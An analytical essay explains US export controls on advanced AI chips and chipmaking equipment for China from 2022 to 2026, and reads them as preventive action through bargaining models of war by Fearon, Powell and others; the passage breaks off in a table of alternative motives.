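# Semiconductor export controls as preventive action against China's rise in AI

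## What are the chip controls, and how have they changed since 2022?

Export controls are government rules that require a licence to sell, ship or give access to listed goods, technology or services. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's access to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (the chip controls) and to the machines, parts and servicing that a factory needs to make such chips (the equipment controls). The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces both.

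The chip controls can be read as preventive action, in which a leading state accepts losses now to stop or slow a rival's expected gain in power. Whether that reading fits depends a good deal on what the rules restrict, for whom and how strictly, and these details have changed every year since 2022.

### Why a few firms hold the supply

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical settings to improve its output. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. AI chips suit it because, unlike ordinary processors, they perform enormous numbers of calculations at the same time (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

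Training an advanced AI model takes a great many chips. In 2024 Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3.1 models with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. One Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of that period, performed roughly 400 trillion operations a second during the training, so a single chip would have needed some 3,000 years. Meta linked up to 16,000 of them and finished in months. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes large numbers of chips. This processing power is usually called compute.

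Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. AMD, also American, is its main competitor, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. All four send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and almost all of that comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

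ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chip factories use to print the finest patterns onto silicon. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan sell much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip. Chipmaking uses American products at nearly every step. TSMC's factories rely on American machines, chip designers everywhere use American design software, and ASML builds the light source for its best machines in San Diego.

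A government that can stop one of these steps can stop the finished chip, and all of the steps take place in the United States or in countries with close ties to it. Washington can restrict American firms directly. To restrict foreign firms, it needs either a friendly government's help or a legal claim over goods made abroad, and it has used both. The Netherlands and Japan have their own equipment controls. Both countries make key chipmaking components for the Chinese market, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026).

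### How a control works in law

BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations restrict trade mainly through licence requirements and rarely ban it outright. Whether a licence is required can depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

Advanced AI chips fall under code 3A090 on the published list of controlled items, which covers chips that pass a performance threshold. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800 that BIS set in 2022.

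How BIS reviews license applications matters as much as the threshold. BIS normally refuses applications under a presumption of denial, weighs each one under case-by-case review, and normally approves them under a presumption of approval. It can therefore open or close a market without changing the threshold, as it did for one Nvidia chip in January 2026.

Some controls depend on who the buyer is or how they plan to use an item. The Entity List names foreign firms and institutions, and a supplier needs a licence to send them items that would otherwise not need one. An end-use control applies when the exporter has "knowledge" that the buyer will use an item for a restricted purpose, such as building a supercomputer in China. Knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the control by choosing not to ask.

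The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some goods made abroad. A chip made in Taiwan can fall under BIS's rules if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. In 2020 BIS applied a version of the rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips.

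BIS can also issue rules quickly, because the 2018 Act exempts it from the usual duty to consult the public before a rule takes effect (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Most of the chip controls are "interim final rules", which take effect before BIS invites comment. When companies complained about this after 2022, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

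### October 2022 to December 2024

Before 2018, American policy let firms throughout the supply chain sell a range of products and services in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. BIS released the first of the chip controls on 7 October 2022 and published the rule on 13 October. JD Supra, a legal news service, reported that parts of it took effect immediately.

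The rule required a licence to send China any processor that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Its equipment controls targeted Chinese factories making any of three kinds of advanced chip: logic chips of the "14 or 16 nanometre" generation or better, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, and storage memory with 128 layers or more. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to support such factories, even if no American goods were involved.

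The control applied only to chips that met thresholds for both processing power and data-exchange speed, so a designer could avoid it by keeping a chip below either one. Nvidia cut the data-exchange speed of its leading chips to 400 gigabytes a second, left their processing power unchanged, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800.

BIS responded with two rules, released on 17 October 2023, and most of their provisions took effect on 17 November. The first rule dropped the data-exchange test. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP reached 4,800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its performance density reached 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and the density test stops designers from selling several small, powerful chips in place of one large one. BIS also created an exception for a band of weaker chips, which exporters can ship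 if they notify BIS and it does not object. The second rule widened the equipment controls.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security also extended the chip licence requirement, which had covered China and Macau, to several dozen more countries, out of concern that buyers there would pass the chips on. It adopted a presumption of approval for most of these countries, but a presumption of denial for any buyer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was in Macau or "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore faced a presumption of denial, while a Singaporean company there did not need a licence. This parent-company test has become central to the later rules.

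On 2 December 2024, BIS imposed controls on high-bandwidth memory and expanded those on chipmaking equipment. A Chinese designer with a good processor could no longer freely buy the memory to go with it. BIS added eight entries to the control list and revised eight others, covering memory, chipmaking equipment and related software (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). New foreign direct product rules extended the equipment controls to machines from other countries. BIS also added 140 names to the Entity List and marked some of them with a "Footnote 5" (Friedman and O'Casey, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024). This mark triggers one of the new foreign direct product rules, so a foreign toolmaker may need an American licence to supply a marked firm.

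### Reversals, 2025 to mid-2026

Until January 2025, each major rule tightened the previous one. The direction since then is harder to read. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) still describes a clear long-term trend of expansion, "albeit in fits and starts". That seems fair based on the text of the rules, although the departures from the trend were large.

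The Biden administration published its most ambitious rule on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies in the first could buy with few limits, while China and the other embargoed countries in the third could buy almost none. Each country in the second tier had a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, and could double it by giving the US government certain assurances. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers that training produces) for the first time.

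The Trump administration announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and partner governments, that it would not enforce the rule, so none of this came into force. A separate rule issued the same week in January remained in place. It requires chip factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, which makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order AI chips from TSMC under a harmless description.

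Meanwhile Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which one of the 2023 tests begins to apply. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 would need a licence anyway. BIS can do this without publishing a rule, and the letter binds only the company that receives it. In July the government reversed its decision and promised licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

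A further rule of 30 September 2025 extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. A Federal Register (2025) notice suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, as part of a trade truce with China.

The largest easing of the controls came in December 2025, when President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The US government would receive 25 per cent of the proceeds, which Trump called a tariff. The administration's reasons for reopening sales are disputed.

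The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the decision into its regulations on 15 January 2026. It still required a licence for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The scores below, for the chips at issue since 2022, are calculated from the makers' specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Treatment for sale to China |
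|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | Outside the 2022 tests; licence needed from October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Outside the 2023 tests; licence needed from April 2025, by letter |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | Presumption of denial, then case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | As for the H200 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

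The new ceiling for case-by-case review is more than four times the limit BIS set in 2022. To qualify, the exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay, that production for China will not take factory capacity from chips for American users, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of every shipment, and the testing must take place in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users who are located, or whose parent companies are located, in China or seven other places.

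The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users inside China or Macau. Sales to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country remained subject to a presumption of denial. So on paper, a Chinese firm had a better chance of getting an H200 for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

There was some confusion over whether the rule on overseas subsidiaries still applied, because BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which overlapped with it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) traces the requirement to November 2023, well before the Diffusion Rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May that exporters should keep applying for licences. In mid-2026 the government also briefly controlled access to the models of Anthropic, an American AI developer.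 This control covered finished AI systems, not hardware.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Under all of these rules, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one in a data centre abroad and use it over the internet. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* gives the example of Megaspeed International, which built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

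This was legal because of an old interpretation. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives the results of a calculation, and no chip or code crosses a border.

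On 16 November 2026 BIS filed an interim final rule to close the route, and the rule took effect on publication three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, a reversal of the normal order, in which BIS drafts and the others comment. (The rule uses "super intelligence" wherever earlier ones had "artificial intelligence", under an executive order on terminology.)

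*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in effect treats large-scale remote access much like an export. It does this through a new end-use control on the chips, which is narrower than changing the legal definition of "export". A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Group D:5 country. BIS will review applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts to users of shopping sites and social media are exempt.

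"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Perkins Coie counts a high-end chip as about 15,800 TPP, which puts the threshold at around 760 chips. Meta's 2024 training run would have taken about four years on 760 such chips, so a Chinese customer below the threshold can still rent enough to run models or train modest ones, but not enough to train a leading one in a useful time. According to Morrison Foerster, the total covers "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as one, so a data-centre operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several such sites.

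The control also applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre in Norway, for example, buys chips for local customers and later begins to serve a Chinese company above the threshold, whoever makes that change needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original purchase. The control still applies if the chip is built into a larger foreign product. Export law often exempts foreign goods that contain only a small share of American content, but this rule has no such exemption.

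The rule also now requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion from those countries too high. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. BIS can add countries to the list. It has also warned governments that they could face import restrictions or a worse standing in the export-control system if they tolerate evasion.

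BIS also made two less conspicuous changes. It narrowed the ways chip factories and packaging firms can overcome the presumption that an advanced design is a controlled AI chip, which makes it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, but kept that rule's licence exception for advanced compute manufacturing. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies to shipments to any country.

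China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the filing (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The pressing matter for the industry is that operators of data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster consider some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these past arrangements contestable, and companies can dispute them in public comments until 19 January 2027.

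## Why would a state try to stop a rival's rise instead of bargaining over it?

Chip controls cost both the United States and China money. American firms lose sales in a large market, and Chinese firms pay more for weaker chips or do without. Both governments know this, so in principle they should be able to reach a deal that leaves both better off than a long fight over chips. Political scientists have studied the same puzzle about war, which states still start even though it destroys far more than export bans do.

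*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that an explanation of war must show why two states could not agree on a peaceful split that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute something worth 1. The weaker state would win a war over it with probability 0.3, and each state would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.2 to the weaker state and 0.6 to the stronger one, and the remaining 0.2 is wasted. Any peaceful split that gives the weaker state between 0.2 and 0.4 leaves both better off. Because such splits exist even when the stronger state expects to win and no world government can stop it, those two facts explain little about why the states fight.

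Fearon finds two convincing answers. One is private information. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japan knew its army was better than Russia believed, but Russia had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and Japan would have weakened its plan of attack by revealing it. The other is a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later have the reason and the power to break it.

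*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that scholars had relied too heavily on information problems to explain war. British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, yet they became more willing to fight as they learned more about his intentions. Better communication can solve an information problem, but a commitment problem can persist even when each side understands the other perfectly.

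### Why a weak state's promise may not hold

A state that is weak now but will be much stronger in ten years might try to avoid war today by offering its rival generous long-term terms. But no court can enforce those terms. Once the rising state is stronger, it will be able to demand new ones, and the rival will probably have to accept them because it would then fight at worse odds. If the coming power shift (a change in relative strength that would let one state demand better terms later than it can now) is large enough, the rival does better by fighting early. Scholars usually call this rival the declining state, even if its economy and army are still growing, because it is losing strength relative to the rising state.

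In Fearon's account, a declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once the other side is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. He gives the 1991 Gulf War as an example. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough of the oil Americans depended on to drive a hard bargain.

Similarly, German and Austrian leaders in 1914 expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so there was little point in offering it. Fearon notes that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and he concludes that fear of Russian growth made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

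The problem comes from what the rival will be able to do, and it doesn't require bad intentions. A government could face it even if it knew its rival's aims exactly. Uncertainty about intentions can make the problem worse, but Fearon treats it as a separate difficulty.

Preventive action targets a rival's future strength, while preemptive action responds to an attack that a state believes is imminent. Fearon compares preemption to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust a truce. Powell finds the same mechanism in both cases, since a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which also shifts power. The two still differ greatly in practice, because a preemptive attacker reacts to something it expects within days, while a preventive one reacts to something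 that may be years away and may never happen.

Writers often confuse "preemption" with "prevention". The strategic theorist Colin Gray complains that people misuse "preemption", and he suspects that some do so deliberately. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive" war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. Its argument rests mainly on Fearon's commitment problem, so "preventive" would be the better word.

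Bargaining is also harder when states are bargaining over a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland. Finland refused, in large part because it did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the two countries went to war. Advanced chips are somewhat similar, because selling them also strengthens the buyer in the next negotiation.

The danger of war depends on how much each concession shifts power. In Fearon's later work, the states never fight as long as small concessions bring only small changes in power. Powell calculates that if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a single concession could cause war only if it raised the other side's chance of winning by at least 0.25. By that reasoning, a government could license chips in small batches and stop when it became worried, unless one more batch would take the buyer past some decisive threshold.

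### The condition for fighting now

A simplified version of Powell's model gives an exact condition for preventive war. Two states divide something worth 1 in every period, forever. The rising state would win a war with probability p1 now and p2 from the next period on. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, but lost trade and ruined industry cost the declining state cD and the rising state cR in every period. Both states value a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain now, where δ is between 0 and 1. In each period of peace, the declining state offers a division, and the rising state accepts it or fights.

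A flow of 1 per period is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) in total. If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability 1 − p1 and pays cD, so it can expect

(1 − p1 − cD)/(1 − δ).

Now suppose it waits. At best, it gets everything in the current period, which is worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state will refuse any share below p2 − cR, because it could get that much by fighting. The declining state therefore offers exactly p2 − cR and keeps 1 − p2 + cR. The most it can expect from peace is

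1 + δ(1 − p2 + cR)/(1 − δ).

It prefers war if the first total is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

1 − p1 − cD > 1 − δp2 + δcR,

and rearranging gives

δp2 − p1 > cD + δcR.

The left side measures the power shift, with the future discounted, and the right side measures what the two states would save by avoiding war. Powell's general result, stated in similar terms, is that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus the states could share by not fighting.

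If δ = 0.9, p1 = 0.3, p2 = 0.6 and each side's costs are 0.1, the left side is 0.54 − 0.3 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, so bargaining fails. In total, the declining state expects 6.0 from war and at most 5.5 from peace, while the rising state expects 2.0 from war and at least 4.5 from peace. The rising state would give up another 0.5 to avoid the war, but it would have to make that concession after it had become strong, when it would no longer have a reason to.

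The two states could still make a deal if the rising state could borrow 0.5 against its future income and hand the money over at once. For this reason, *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), an article in *Conflict Management and Peace Science*, adds a bond market to the standard model. Expensive borrowing makes war more likely in the expanded model, and the article presents evidence for this effect from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992.

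A declining state can also try to change p2. Suppose export controls hold it to 0.5. The left side falls to 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.15, which is below 0.19, so a bargain exists, and the declining state can now get up to 6.4 from peace. Keeping p2 below about 0.54 is enough, so the controls do not have to freeze the rival's strength at 0.3. They are worth imposing as long as they cost the declining state less than the 0.4 by which peace now beats war.

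These numbers only illustrate the logic. Nobody knows p1 or p2 for the United States and China, and in disputes short of war "probability of winning" has to stand in for bargaining strength in general. The result also depends on who makes the offers. Fearon lets the rising state make the demands and counts the cost of war once, which gives the condition δp2 − p1 > cD(1 − δ)². With δ at 0.9, a single cost of 1 is equivalent to 0.1 per period, so the right side falls to 0.01. The declining state would then fight even if controls held p2 to 0.5. To prevent war, controls would have to hold p2 below about 0.34. In this model, a rising state therefore runs a much greater risk of preventive war when it makes the demands than when it has to take what it is offered.

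Both authors mostly treat each state as a single actor, though Powell shows that domestic politics can cause bargaining to fail in a similar way. If fighting and winning improves a leader's chances of staying in office, the leader may prefer a larger share of a smaller national income to a smaller share of a larger one, and refuse a settlement that would benefit the country.

Powell also describes a motive that requires no shift in power. A state may decide that deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war "or into some form of dictatorial government". Eisenhower did not start such a war, but a government in a long and costly technology race may be similarly tempted.

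### Sudden, slow and hidden shifts

Powell emphasises shifts that are both large and rapid, which economic growth seldom produces. *Known Unknowns*, a 2014 article by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro in *International Organization*, argues that dangerous shifts almost always come from a government's decision to build new military capabilities quickly. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, gives the example of Japan and West Germany, whose economies were gaining on the American one in the 1980s. Neither country built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and according to the article, the United States never considered them security threats. This may understate American concern, since Washington pressed Japan into a semiconductor trade agreement in 1986 and a Pentagon advisory panel warned the next year about American dependence on foreign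 chips.

If a rising state can choose whether to build up its power, a declining rival can try to deter it. Debs and Monteiro argue that the rising state will not make an investment that its rival can see and would go to war to stop. Peace should then hold, even though the commitment problem remains. The risk of war comes from investments that the rival cannot observe well. The rising state may gamble on a secret programme, and the rival may attack a programme that does not exist. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

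This account does not fit AI neatly. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its owner is running or how good the software is. The same chips can serve online shoppers and military planners, so an outside government cannot easily tell military investment from ordinary growth. Both features make deterrence harder for AI than for a missile programme, for example.

Slow shifts can also be dangerous if they last. Colin Krainin made this argument in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017), in the journal *Political Science Research and Methods*. The condition above extends easily to his concern. If the rising state's chance of winning will reach p2 only after k periods, the declining state prefers war now to peace throughout the rise when

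δᵏp2 − p1 > cD + δᵏcR.

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.6 in ten equal steps. No single step comes close to justifying a war. If δ is 0.9, the whole rise does not justify one either, because the losses come too late to matter much. But if δ is 0.99, the left side is again about 0.24 and the right side about 0.19, so a patient government would rather fight at the start than accept ten periods of decline.

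*Preventive war and sovereign debt* presents a model in which less likely but more extreme power shifts are the most dangerous. A small chance that AI gives one country an overwhelming advantage looks more like this case than like steady economic growth.

### Denial and coercion

The condition compares war with peace, but governments have many options in between. Peter Schram, in *When Deterrence Fails*, studies "hassling", his term for low-level operations that slow a rival's growth. Ling Chen and Miles Evers have extended power transition theory to economic weapons. A state that uses such a weapon may have either of two aims, and what happens next depends heavily on which it has.

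Coercion means imposing or threatening a penalty that will be dropped if the target meets a demand, such as freezing a rival's bank accounts until it signs a treaty. Denial means withholding what the target needs to do something, whatever it promises. A government practises denial when it refuses to sell a rival the machines for making advanced chips and asks for nothing in return.

*Economic sanctions as deterrents and constraints* (Kustra 2023, *Journal of Peace Research*) formally models sanctions that work by constraining the target. A government may gain more from limiting a rival's activity than it loses from the sanctions, even if the rival never gives in. It then has good reason to act without warning, because making a demand first would give the rival time to continue the activity. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave much the same reason for issuing chip controls without prior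 consultation. Kustra also finds that such sanctions can occur when both sides have full information, and can last indefinitely. A long-running sanction that has won no concessions may therefore still be achieving its purpose.

The commitment problem favours denial over coercion. Coercion seeks a promise from the rising state, but the declining state cannot rely on promises about the period after the shift in power. Denial lowers p2 directly. But because the target gains nothing by behaving better, it has a strong reason to look for substitutes and no reason to negotiate over the activity itself.

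Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* quotes the peace researcher David Cortright, who argues that sanctions need an offer to lift them in order to work. That advice makes sense for coercion but can defeat a policy of denial, because a government that lifted a denial measure would give the rival the power it had been withholding and get only a promise in return.

### Can sanctions take the place of war?

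In *Sanctions and Preventive War* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*), McCormack and Pascoe (2017) add sanctions to the bargaining model and argue that a state can use them to smooth a power shift that would otherwise lead to preventive war. The sanctions act as military containment and may preserve the existing balance without winning any new concession.

In the model, as *Peace Science Digest* describes it, two states in conflict decide whether to impose sanctions and whether to fight or accept the other's terms. Moderate sanctions make war much less likely if they reduce consumption in both countries and shift military power towards the country that imposes them.

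McCormack and Pascoe assume the shift in military power, so their result cannot show that any particular sanctions cause one. A ban on chip sales could speed up the shift it was supposed to slow if it mainly encouraged the target to build its own industry. Determining whether that has happened in China requires evidence about chips and factories.

Sanctions can be too weak to prevent war. In the example above, controls that lowered p2 from 0.6 to 0.56 would cost both sides money and still leave the declining state preferring war. If controls only postpone a sudden jump, the declining state faces the same calculation again when the jump is one period away. Controls help more if they spread the rise over many periods, although if Krainin is right, even this may not satisfy a government that plans decades ahead.

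Sanctions can also be too severe. A target that expects them to cripple it may rush to arm, or attack before they take full effect, because the sanctions have made it the declining state. China could reason the same way about the chip controls. Japan, for example, depended heavily on American oil and attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after the American oil embargo of 1941. A sanction's severity depends on how much the two economies rely on each other, so a ban that is trivial for one country may be intolerable for another.

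In Schram's model, a state can hassle a rising rival to slow its growth. The rising state does not know how well the other state can do this, so it does not know how fast it can grow without provoking a response. Schram finds that a state with better means of hassling can end up worse off, because the rising state changes its strategy in response.

McCormack and Pascoe support their argument with two cases in which states used sanctions to destroy an adversary's military capability. One is the American sanctions on Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. According to *Peace Science Digest*, Iran's defence budget and armed forces had grown dramatically in the years before, but depended on Western weapons and spare parts. When the supply stopped, Iran turned to poor replacements, and much of its equipment broke down. By the end of the war, only 12 of its original 500 helicopters worked.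 It received 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before the war, and less than a quarter of the aircraft it had planned to buy.

Sanctions were only one cause of these losses. Iran fought Iraq for eight years, and combat would have destroyed many helicopters even with a full supply of parts. The undelivered tanks are better evidence of the sanctions' effect, although revolution and war also disrupt a country's purchases. The case shows fairly clearly that an army built on imported equipment is vulnerable when its suppliers withdraw. It is less useful for judging whether sanctions prevented a war, because Iran was already fighting one.

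McCormack and Pascoe argue that sanctions should be judged against what would have happened without them, and this is the most useful part of their argument for assessing export controls. A comparison with conditions before the sanctions began can mislead. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning would have gone from 0.3 to 0.6 without sanctions but reaches only 0.5 with them. The sanctions have then made a peaceful bargain possible, even though they look like a failure because the rival has grown much stronger.

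This standard is correct, but officials can abuse it by claiming that almost any disappointing result would have been worse without their policy. They need an independent estimate of what would have happened otherwise, preferably one that could have contradicted that claim.

Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, show one way to make such an estimate. They combine a model of trade with a model of diplomacy and war, fit the combined model to data on Russia and Ukraine, and calculate the probability of conflict under different sanctions. They find that when Ukraine reduced its economic ties with Russia after 2014, it limited the damage war would do to its economy but also made war more likely.

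The condition for preventive war shows why both effects can occur together. Lost trade is part of the cost of war, so two countries that have already stopped trading have less to lose by fighting. Suppose controls hold p2 to 0.5, which makes a bargain possible when war costs each side 0.1. If the same controls reduce trade so much that war would cost each side only 0.07, the right side of the condition falls to 0.133 while the left side stays at 0.15, and the declining state prefers war again.

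## Were the controls meant to stop a shift in power?

Whether the chip controls were preventive action depends on what American officials were trying to do. A government can have good reason to hold back a rival and still act for a different reason.

*Wars without Gun Smoke* (Chen and Evers, 2023) applies power transition theory to global supply chains. Evers summarises the argument for a general audience in *Why the United States Is Losing the Tech War With China* (2024), writing that Washington is waging "a preventive economic war to stop China from becoming a peer competitor".

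Their argument starts from the division of labour in chipmaking. Firms in a dominant state tend to do the profitable work that others find hard to copy, while firms in a rising state do low-margin manufacturing and assembly. American chip designers, for example, capture 54 per cent of the value added in making semiconductors, and Chinese manufacturers buy nearly 60 per cent of the world's supply. The dominant state can therefore slow its rival's rise without fighting by cutting off products the rival cannot yet make. Evers sees the same pattern in earlier power transitions, in which rising states usually responded by subsidising their own industries, though this history is weaker evidence of the dominant states' motives than of how their rivals responded.

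Evers's evidence for American motives is mainly a sequence of events. Washington used to restrict only cutting-edge chips with possible military uses, and trusted American firms to "run faster" than Chinese ones. After Beijing published its "Made in China" industrial strategy in 2015, concern spread in Washington that China's power was growing faster than expected, with the help of American commercial technology. The United States then restricted advanced chips for civilian and military buyers alike and began to subsidise its own chip industry. This sequence fits a preventive policy, in which a state acts after its expectations change. But several other motives could have produced the same sequence, so the case depends heavily on what officials said.

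### What officials said

The most quoted statement comes from *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (2022), a speech that President Joe Biden's national security adviser gave three weeks before BIS released the first chip controls. Sullivan said the United States had followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

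The two approaches diverge quickly. Under a sliding scale, the best chip China can buy improves whenever American firms release a better one. BIS instead set a fixed ceiling of 4,800 on a chip's processing score in 2022 and did not raise it until January 2026. Nvidia's leading chip was just above that ceiling in 2020, and its B200 scores more than seven times that limit.

Sullivan also described China as "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership", which is close to the fear that the preventive reading requires. When he said in the same speech that export controls could be "more than just a preventative tool", he was talking about Russia, which had resorted to putting dishwasher chips in military equipment, rather than about the rise of a rival power. He seems to have meant that controls can wear down an army already at war as well as keep goods out of the wrong hands.

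After the rules were published, officials described their aims more narrowly. The Commerce Department said that China's military used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and BIS also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. In the Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) collects several official assurances about the controls. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in November 2022 that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China", and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in April 2023 that the controls were not meant to stifle China's modernisation.

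The White House called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies. The controls were fairly narrow at first. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the rules concentrated on data-centre chips and left out consumer devices such as gaming chips, but warns that consumer chips were becoming powerful enough to serve some of the same purposes.

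Outside analysts were sceptical. Kot quotes Jon Bateman, who thought the economic harm to China would be "well out of proportion" to the stated military concerns, and Gregory Allen, who wrote that the rules would "choke off China's access to the future of AI". Sullivan's speech deserves more weight than the later assurances, because officials defending a published rule to Beijing and to nervous allies had a strong reason to make it sound limited. Still, the speech and the assurances can both be true, since a government may leave most of a rival's economy alone while trying to hold back the part it thinks will matter most for future power.

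### Other explanations for the same rules

At least five other motives could have led Washington to restrict chips. Each would normally produce somewhat different rules.

| Motive | Expected scope | Expected timing | Demand attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive action | Whatever adds most to China's future power, civilian uses included | Before China catches up | None |
| Military denial | Military buyers and weapons work | When military use comes to light | None, but proof of civilian use should earn a licence |
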